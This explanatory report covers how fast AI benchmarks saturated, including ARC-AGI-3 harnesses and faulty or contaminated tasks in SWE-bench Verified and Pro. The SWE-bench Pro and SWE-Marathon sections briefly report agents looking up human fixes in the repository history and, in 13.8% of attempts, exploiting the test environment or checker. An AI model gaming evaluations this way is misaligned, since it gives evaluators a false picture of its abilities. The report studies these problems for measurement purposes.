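|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six runs that average 98.3%. With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on effort, and Astra does worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning has nothing for the harness to delete and writes more of its plans into the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter runs cost $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

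The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues against the higher score. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web also argues an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the only one that treats all developers alike, and believes a truly general AI should be able to win with it.

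On the other side, people remember their earlier thinking as they play the games, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. OpenAI's settings are also the ones its customers normally get. Chollet largely accepted this argument in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to software made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, if testers state them and the cost. He admitted that different settings for different developers could make comparisons uneven.

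His distinction matters because software tailored to a particular game can produce high scores that mean little. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had hand-built a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, and OpenAI could not study the games behind Astra's 99.9% in advance, so that score is good evidence of what Astra can do with a working memory. The Standard score is still the right one for measuring progress since March, because the earlier results came from the Standard harness.

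At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept compact notes on positions, rules and planned moves in a code of its own. A model that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

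People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's best run cost $18,817. Even if the semi-private set contained all 110 games outside the public demonstration set, the run would have cost $171 per game.

### Did models learn the format?

Chollet and colleagues believe that the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 come partly from a new kind of overfitting. Testing on private tasks detects ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. But the developer of a reasoning model can also have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train the reasoning model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a private task may be so similar to one the model has practised that it needs little new thinking.

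The main evidence that ARC material appeared in training data comes from a single model's reasoning. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have been trained on ARC material and recognised the format.

This is good evidence that the models had seen ARC data, but weak evidence that it gave them an unfair advantage. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with many programs and discussions about them, so any model trained on the internet would probably pick up the colour code, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a task's hidden rule. ARC Prize also published its training tasks so that solvers could learn the format. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether developers trained on ARC data deliberately, or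 how much it raised the scores.

Cognizant's small model offers indirect support. It was trained only on ARC puzzles and still solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so practice with the format can clearly help a lot on that test. The model scored 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that practice helps less there, at least for such a small model.

The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 also fit the claim, since models that had mastered the grids failed when the format changed. But the games, unlike the grids, require exploration and a long memory, and the harness was deleting part of that memory. Any of these could have caused the low scores.

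Similar doubts now apply to the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this typical of a model trained on similar games. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better logical reasoning, and the Witness results don't show what Anthropic used for training. Both explanations may be partly right, since practice on many small games could teach a model how to explore as well as the format.

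Testers could give a model the older tests' private tasks with the digits shuffled or replaced by unfamiliar symbols. Most hidden rules would stay the same, so a large drop in the score would mean that the model relies on the familiar format. The foundation's remedy is to make private tasks differ more from the published ones.

### The scores in November 2026

The best models now score at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 too. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, so the comparable figure for Astra is 99.9%.

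Smaller models still score poorly on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2 but scores 5.8% on the games, and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, solves 81.7% and scores 2.6%. These results resemble those of the leading models in early 2026, so the games still separate models that the grids no longer separate well. Part of the gap may again come from the harness, if these models ran without the memory features.

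ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. In September, it was considering how a future benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Either would be much harder to score automatically than a finished grid or a completed level.

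## How fast did real software-engineering tasks fall?

In October 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 of those tasks that programmers had checked. That score is hard to interpret because about 82 of the 500 tasks have faults that should make even a correct fix fail. A model with no prior knowledge of the answers should score at most about 84%. Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that also has faulty tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

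### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench tasks come from the history of 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python. One of them is SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that its function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task, which runs as follows:

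1. The evaluator restores SymPy to its state just before a contributor fixed the bug.
2. The model receives the user's report and the code, but not the tests.
3. The model edits the code so that the variable always has a value. Its answer is a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.
4. A program applies the patch and runs the tests. One test, which came with the contributor's fix, gives kernS the same expression and checks that it returns 2x/(x − 1). Other tests check that existing features still work.

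The model gets credit only if every test passes. Its patch can look quite different from the contributor's, and the project's maintainers wouldn't necessarily accept a patch that passes.

Jimenez and colleagues built the set automatically. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The typical task also has about 51 tests for existing features. The process makes it easy to add new tasks, but it included no human check that the issue report contained enough information to pass the tests.

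### How agents raised the first scores

The keyword search used for Claude 2's launch score held the model back. In almost half of the tasks, this kind of search found none of the files that the human fix had changed, and the model could not look for them itself. Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model from 2024, scored only 3.79% with the same method.

An agent is a model with software around it, called a harness, that lets it act repeatedly. It can open a file, run a command, read the output and decide what to do next, so it can find the faulty code itself. By August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the full SWE-bench set. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based harness and 28.3% with an agent called CodeR. Nearly all of that tenfold gain came from the harness, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

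### The human-checked set of 500

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required the program to display an exactly worded warning that the setting was no longer in use. The developers had agreed on the wording in a discussion that the model couldn't see, so even an excellent programmer given the same information would almost certainly have failed.

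OpenAI and the SWE-bench team hired 93 software developers to look for such problems in 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to reject it. They objected to vague descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and to unfair tests in 61.1%, and the review removed 68.3% of the tasks in total. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

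GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original one. The model was the same, so the increase came from the choice of tasks. If every rejected task had been impossible, its score would have risen to about 50% (16/0.317). GPT-4o must therefore have solved roughly one in twelve of the rejected tasks, which means the developers threw out some sound ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict.

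The new set was also somewhat easier. The developers estimated that 196 of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counted 161 tasks in the set that need changes to only one or two lines. But easier tasks don't explain the whole increase, because OpenAI found that agents also did better within each level of difficulty.

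### The record on SWE-bench Verified and Pro

The top score on Verified rose by about 42 points in the first year, to 74.9%. It then gained only six points, to 80.9%, in the six months before February 2026. Scores rose quickly again that spring. Agentpedia, an online reference site, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safety restrictions and is available only to selected partners.

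| Date | System | Original set | Verified | Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | 1.96% | – | – |
| August 2024 | Best agent | 20% | – | – |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with an agentless harness | 16% | 33.2% | – |
| About August 2025 | Best score | – | 74.9% | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | – | – | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | Best score | – | 80.9% | – |
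| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Anthropic reported the June scores itself in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic generally ran the models at maximum effort and averaged five trials.

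Developers have not always tested their models on all 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, mainly because some tasks didn't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks. The effect is usually tiny. Dropping those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Better agents or better models?

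The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts any system, including some that make several attempts and pick the best, so its scores reflect differences between agents as well as between models. To measure progress in models alone, SWE-bench also runs a "bash only" comparison, in which every model uses the same simple agent and can only run bash commands.

Deng and colleagues tested models on private company code, using the same agent for each. GPT-4o solved 3.6% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1, released about a year later, solved 17.8%. The roughly fivefold gain therefore came from better models.

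By 2026, switching from one good agent to another changed scores less. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's own agent and 78.2% with a neutral one. Fable 5 scored 83.1% and 80.4% in a similar pair of runs. An outdated agent can still lower a model's score by more than that. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, testing environments and token limits in February 2026, and says scores improved significantly. It now shows only results from the new set-up by default, since the older results understate what the models could do.

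Better agents probably account for most of the progress up to August 2024, and better models for most of it afterwards. Their contributions can't be separated exactly, because developers improved both at once and trained their newer models to work as agents.

### Faulty tests in Verified

The slow six months raised the question of whether models had reached a limit of their own or a limit of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks:

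| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the code | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has the first fault. The task is to add a feature to the diagrams that pylint draws. The tests require a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a programmer who builds the feature correctly but picks another name fails.

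The second fault appears in another SymPy task. The original contributor fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

If nobody can honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the achievable maximum is:

- sound tasks: 500 − 82 = 418
- highest honest score: 418/500 = 83.6%

This figure depends on the other 362 tasks being fair and all 82 being impossible. The first assumption is reasonable because o3 solved those tasks consistently. The second may be too strict, since OpenAI calls the 82 "extremely difficult or impossible" and a strong model might legitimately pass a few. Without the seven miscellaneous cases, the maximum would be 85%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which would put the maximum between 90% and 95%. OpenAI's figure deserves more weight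 for the tasks it covers because several engineers examined each one. The 80.9% record was already close to the resulting limit, which probably explains much of the slow stretch.

The audit could not show how many tasks have the opposite fault, tests so weak that a wrong repair passes. Such tasks would mostly be among those o3 solved consistently, which the engineers didn't review. Weak tests raise scores without changing the maximum, so even a score below 84% may include points for wrong repairs.

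### What does a score above 84% mean?

Fable 5's score of 95.0% means it passed 475 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so it must have passed at least 25 of them.

One possible explanation is contamination, since developers train models on public code like this. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required adding a setting called edit_only to Django, a toolkit for building websites, though the task description did not explicitly ask for it. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had gained this setting around version 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. The model could have learned about the setting from Django's release notes without seeing SWE-bench, but a programmer working from the bug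 report alone would not have known about it.

OpenAI then checked models from three companies for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and up to 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce memorised details. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much.

- GPT-5.2 saw a short piece of one description and produced the exact human fix, including the names of the file and function.
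- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and reproduced details of the description and the fix.

These examples prove that each model had seen some of the material, whereas Claude 2 had shown little sign of contamination in 2023. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it gives no figures for this. It also doesn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so the examples can't show how much memory raised any score.

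Memorization may not explain all 57 passes. A model that knows a project's conventions well may guess the name of a missing function, and some of the 82 tasks may be more feasible than the reviewers thought. But passing so many of them is poor evidence that a model is good at repairing software, whether it remembers the details or guesses them.

Even if Fable 5 passed all 82 faulty tasks, it still solved 393 of the 418 sound ones, or 94%. Verified therefore has little room to measure further progress by the best models, and the sound tasks have the same contamination problem. Testing models on bug reports newer than their training data would show how well they do without memorised fixes. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that others could add such tasks.

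OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI still runs Verified but now labels it "Flawed".

### How SWE-bench Pro tried to avoid these faults

Deng and colleagues at Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. They wanted longer tasks, so they excluded small edits. The average human fix in SWE-bench Pro changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Some tasks could take days for a professional to complete.

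The 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and fall into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private company projects | Only the scores are public |

To limit contamination, the benchmark includes open-source projects only if they have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but it is at most a legal obstacle, since anyone can still download the code. The commercial tasks are better protected because Scale AI bought access to their code from start-ups.

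They also tried to prevent unfair tests. People rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements, and the task states any function names the tests expect. That should prevent failures like the one in pylint. Engineers ran the official fix several times to find unreliable tests, and discarded tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

These additions make the tasks less like ordinary work, where programmers often have to work out what a vague request means. Deng and colleagues chose to measure whether a model can carry out a well-described change.

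### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting score depends on the test settings, though. Deng and colleagues' revised paper gives 41.8% for GPT-5, which came out a month before the benchmark. From that score, models gained about 39 points instead of 57, which is still much faster than their progress on Verified during its slow stretch.

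SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 56.4% in December 2025, a record at the time. The following June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* listed 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Fable 5. Agentpedia lists 80.0% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5, a difference of about two tasks.

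The models did much worse on private code. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public set but 15.7% on the commercial one, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of company code. Contamination of the public set would produce the same pattern, and different test settings may have widened the gap. Scores on the held-out set would show whether developers had tuned their models to the public tasks, but the paper doesn't report them.

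### Which faults lower the ceiling?

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two separate reviews then examined them. One review found 200 broken tasks, using AI agents to run the code and inspect failed attempts before a researcher made the final judgment. The other, in which five engineers assessed each task, found 249.

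OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Tests may demand details that the description omits, the description may leave out a requirement, or it may point the model towards the wrong behaviour. All three reject good work and lower the achievable maximum. The fourth type is a test that checks too little and accepts an incomplete repair. A faultless solver still passes such a task, so the maximum stays the same, but weaker models get credit they haven't earned. The ceiling calculation should therefore leave out the fourth type:

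| | Review with AI agents | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| All broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly tests that accept incomplete repairs | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Faults that reject good repairs | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest honest score | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews differ on how many tasks are broken but give nearly the same ceiling, because most of the difference comes from tests that are too lenient. The engineers often found several faults in one task, so a few tasks in the second row may also reject good repairs, which would lower the ceiling slightly.

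The top score of 80.3% is above both ceilings, by about 26 to 37 tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had independently checked the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, so a score of 80.3% would be possible if fewer than about 20% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Memorised fixes seem to be a smaller problem on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. But a model can also look up the human fix during the test if the evaluator leaves later changes in the project's record of changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models did this.

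This kind of copying is easier to stop than memorisation. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a model for scientific work, describes changing the official test environment so that agents couldn't find the answers in the record. Epoch AI deletes the later history from its Verified tasks and cuts off network access. Scores from set-ups without such protection may be partly due to agents looking up the answers.

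OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro about five months after making it. The company now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for evaluating models, because the tests in real projects were written to check one change rather than every valid solution.

### Terminal-Bench and other successors

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer that it controls by typing commands. One early task has the agent fit curves to peaks in a set of measurements and save the results in a file. Later versions also include work outside programming, such as producing mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. A program checks the finished files instead of comparing the agent's steps with a reference solution.

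Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 64% on it a month later. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored about 83% on version 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team had asked for harder tasks in March, and version 3.0 began with 74 of them. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1.

The reviewers of version 3.0 test each proposed task with an agent that tries to cheat. The checking program runs on a separate system, so an agent can't tamper with it. Agents may use the internet but are told not to search for solutions to the task.

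Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a revision of version 3.0 that removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours. Of the removed tasks, two had become too easy, two had public solutions, two triggered refusals, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The version 4.0 scores below come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which contains no SWE-bench results.

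| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 57.9% |

Part of the apparent progress between versions 3.0 and 4.0 comes from the revision. Fable 5 gained almost 11 points without any change to the model. Removing eight tasks explains at most about four of those points, and only if Fable 5 had failed all eight (25/66 = 38%). The repairs, longer time limits and differences in how the testers ran the model probably account for most of the rest. Comparisons within version 4.0 are safer. Astra scored about 21 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its lead over Fable 5.1 amounts to only one or two tasks.

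The gap between Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash varies between tests. On DeepSWE, another coding test in OpenAI's table, Astra scored 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%, about a third of Astra's score.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 much longer tasks in June. An attempt uses 27 million tokens on average, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the test environment or the checking program instead of doing the work as intended. Twenty tasks are too few to rank models with similar scores.

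Newer models have appeared since Astra's launch. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that in October Google claimed the lead in nearly every category, including coding by agents. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon were also available. The Chinese news site IT之家's weekly summary, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), gives their ratings on Arena, where people compare two models' work without knowing which models produced it. Fable 5.2 ranks first for web-page design with 1,824 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fifth with 1,766. On the usual rating formula, voters would prefer Fable 5.2's work to GPT-6.2 Astra's about 58% of the time, though they judge what they like and don't run hidden tests.

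## Which tests fell fastest, and how far can their speeds be compared?

Scores reached 50% fastest on SWE-bench Pro, in three months, and 90% fastest on FrontierMath Tier 4, in 14 months. ARC-AGI-3 would be the fastest to 90%, at under six months, if the score with OpenAI's memory features counts. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam had reached only 54.8% after 22 months. The order depends on the milestone, the harness and the score at launch, so small differences in speed mean little.

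### Months from launch to each milestone

This report counts the months from each test's launch to the first dated score at or above the milestone. Each count is an upper limit, because an earlier model may have reached the milestone without a dated score being recorded.

| Test | Launch | Launch score | Months to 50% | Months to human baseline | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | About 60 | About 75 (97–98%, two people) | About 75 |
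| SWE-bench, original set | October 2023 | 1.96% | Not reported (20% in August 2024) | None stated | Not reported |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 6 | About 12 (65%, experts) | 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 12 | None stated | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 16 | 12 (20–30%, teams) | Not yet (87% in June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | January 2025 | 8.0% | 19 | No firm baseline | Not yet (54.8% in November 2026) |
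| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% | 11 | 11 (60%, average tester) | 16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6% | 11 | None stated | 14 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 3 | None stated | Not yet (80.3% in June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 0.37% | Under 6 | Under 6 (estimated 48%, average tester) | Not yet (62.7% in September 2026) |

Top scores on SWE-bench Verified probably took between five and 12 months to reach 50%. In a self-published study, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found no score above 49.0% among five leading models released before 2025.

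FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 may be marked "Not yet" only because GPT-6 Astra hasn't been tested on them. Digital Applied lists Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at about 87% in June. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4 problems, so it would probably pass 90% on Tiers 1–3.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest case of a saturated test. On 12 September, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. AI systems have now solved every problem at least once, though none has solved them all in a single published run.

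### How the milestone changes the order

GPQA was the third-fastest test to reach 50% but the fourth-fastest of the five that have reached 90%. Its early rise was helped by a launch score of 39%, and guessing alone would score about 25%. After correcting for guessing, a score of 50% requires a raw score of 62.5%, which took about 12 months to reach, compared with six for a raw 50%. A corrected 90% requires a raw 92.5%, which took about 27 months.

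Ranking the tests by average speed gives yet another order. GPQA's top score rose by about 1.7 points a month up to September 2026, compared with 2.1 for Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA looks slower only because its top score had almost no room left to rise in the final year. Until it passed 90%, it rose by an average of 2.2 points a month.

The human baselines are even harder to compare, because the 60% baseline on ARC-AGI-2 is the score of an average member of the public, while the 65% baseline on GPQA is the score of people with PhDs in the subject.

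A 90% milestone is a poor way to compare tests with many faulty tasks. Without memorising or guessing hidden details, even a perfect solver could score only about 76% on SWE-bench Pro and 84% on SWE-bench Verified. The limit on Humanity's Last Exam is probably between 70% and 85%. The 22 months Verified took to reach 90% may therefore partly measure how long models took to memorise or guess those details.

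Other kinds of test also level off below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the best scores across types of benchmark. On the mathematics tests where the top models had become hard to tell apart, the best scores were nearly perfect. The top models were also hard to tell apart on most writing tests and on two older question-answering tests, but they scored well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to information missing from the task, such as a reader's taste, but wrong answer keys or a weakness shared by all the models could produce the same pattern.

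Scores also depend on how many times a model has to succeed. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of Epoch AI's two runs on Tier 4, but it would have scored 17% if one success per problem were enough and 8% if it needed both. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated tries and close variants of a prompt. Much of that drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would succeed on four independent tries in a row only 89% of the time. Still, models would reach 90% later on a benchmark that required consistency than on one that counted single tries.

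Evaluators sometimes retire a test before models score highly on it, so a retirement date is a poor substitute for a saturation date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the full Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond, and uses HLE-Diamond in the current index instead. GPQA Diamond was already saturated by then, but the best score on the full HLE was only about 55%.

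### How harnesses and corrected tasks change the order

Each row of this table gives two defensible counts for the same milestone:

| Test and milestone | Stricter count | Looser count |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 50% | 19 months (full exam, no tools) | 6 months (text-only questions with tools, self-reported) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 50% | 11 months (model alone) | 8 months (with Poetiq's software) |
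| ARC-AGI-3, 90% | Not yet (Standard harness) | Under 6 months (Provider Adapter) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 50% | 11 months (first scores on the corrected problems) | 8 months (estimate for GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected problems) |
| SWE-bench, 90% | 32 months (from the launch of the original set) | 22 months (from the launch of Verified) |

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam reached 50% as quickly as scores on GPQA when models could use tools, but took three times as long when they couldn't. ARC-AGI-3 was the fastest test to reach 90% if we count runs where the harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves. Without that, scores have not yet reached 90%.

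The SWE-bench row shows a different problem, which is choosing a start date. SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, but its tasks had been available since October 2023 as part of the original SWE-bench. The earlier date is better for measuring how quickly models solved the tasks, and the later date for measuring how quickly scores rose on the published test. The same choice arises with any corrected or reduced set. Scores on HLE-Diamond reached 80.2% within two months of its release, but its questions were selected from an exam that was already 20 months old.

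### Comparing tests over the same months

Launch dates distort the comparison too. ARC-AGI-1 came out when language models could barely attempt its puzzles, whereas ARC-AGI-3 met the models of 2026 after only a few months. Comparing all the tests over the same period removes this difference. Gemini 3 Pro has scores on many of them from November 2025, which can serve as a common starting point:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Best score, summer 2026 | Gain in points |
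|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 88% (corrected problems) | 69 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 92.5% | 61 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 38% | 87% (corrected problems) | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 55.5% | 18 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.7% | 95.5% | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on Humanity's Last Exam as on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but over the following months the exam's top score rose only about a third as much as FrontierMath's. The correction of FrontierMath explains part of this difference, since it accounts for perhaps half of FrontierMath's gain. ARC-AGI-2 had no such correction, and its top score started below the exam's and finished far above it. The exam's slower rise is therefore not just a result of when it came out. The exam's two scores come from different testers, but the testers' results have been close enough that this can't account for a gap of 40 points.

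Even over the same months, a point on one test is not worth a point on another. Amin compared SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores for 34 models from ten developers and fitted a straight line:

GPQA score ≈ 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

Each additional point on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, was associated with about half a point more on GPQA's science questions. A model scoring 50% on SWE-bench Verified would be expected to score about 72% on GPQA, above the experts' 65%, so the halfway mark on the first test corresponds to a much later stage on the second. This relationship is only a rough guide, because a model's GPQA score can be 16 points above or below the prediction, and developers reported most of the scores themselves.

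### How a low launch score exaggerates later speed

Designers often aim for low scores at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start at 0.1–10% on a new benchmark, and considers one that starts at 80% already obsolete. It also relays advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero if they were three times better. Most tests in the first table started below 10%, except GPQA, ARC-AGI-1 and the two later SWE-bench sets.

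Adversarial filtering can produce a low score without making the questions much harder. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate questions and model A answers 300 correctly. The designer removes those 300, so A scores 0% on the remaining 700.

Model B is just as able as A, but its errors are unrelated to A's. It also answers 30% of the candidates correctly, which works out at about 90 of the removed questions and 210 of the remaining ones:

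- model A: 0/700 = 0%
- model B: 210/700 = 30%

If B comes out a month after A, the top score jumps from 0% to 30% even though models have not improved. Adding more models to the filter doesn't prevent this. Filtering with four models like A, with unrelated errors, would leave about 240 questions (0.7⁴ × 1,000). All four would score 0% on those questions, and B would still score 30%.

Real models share many of their errors, which makes the jump smaller. If B could answer 200 of the 300 removed questions, it would have only 100 correct answers left and would score 14%. If it could answer the same 300 as A, it would also score zero.

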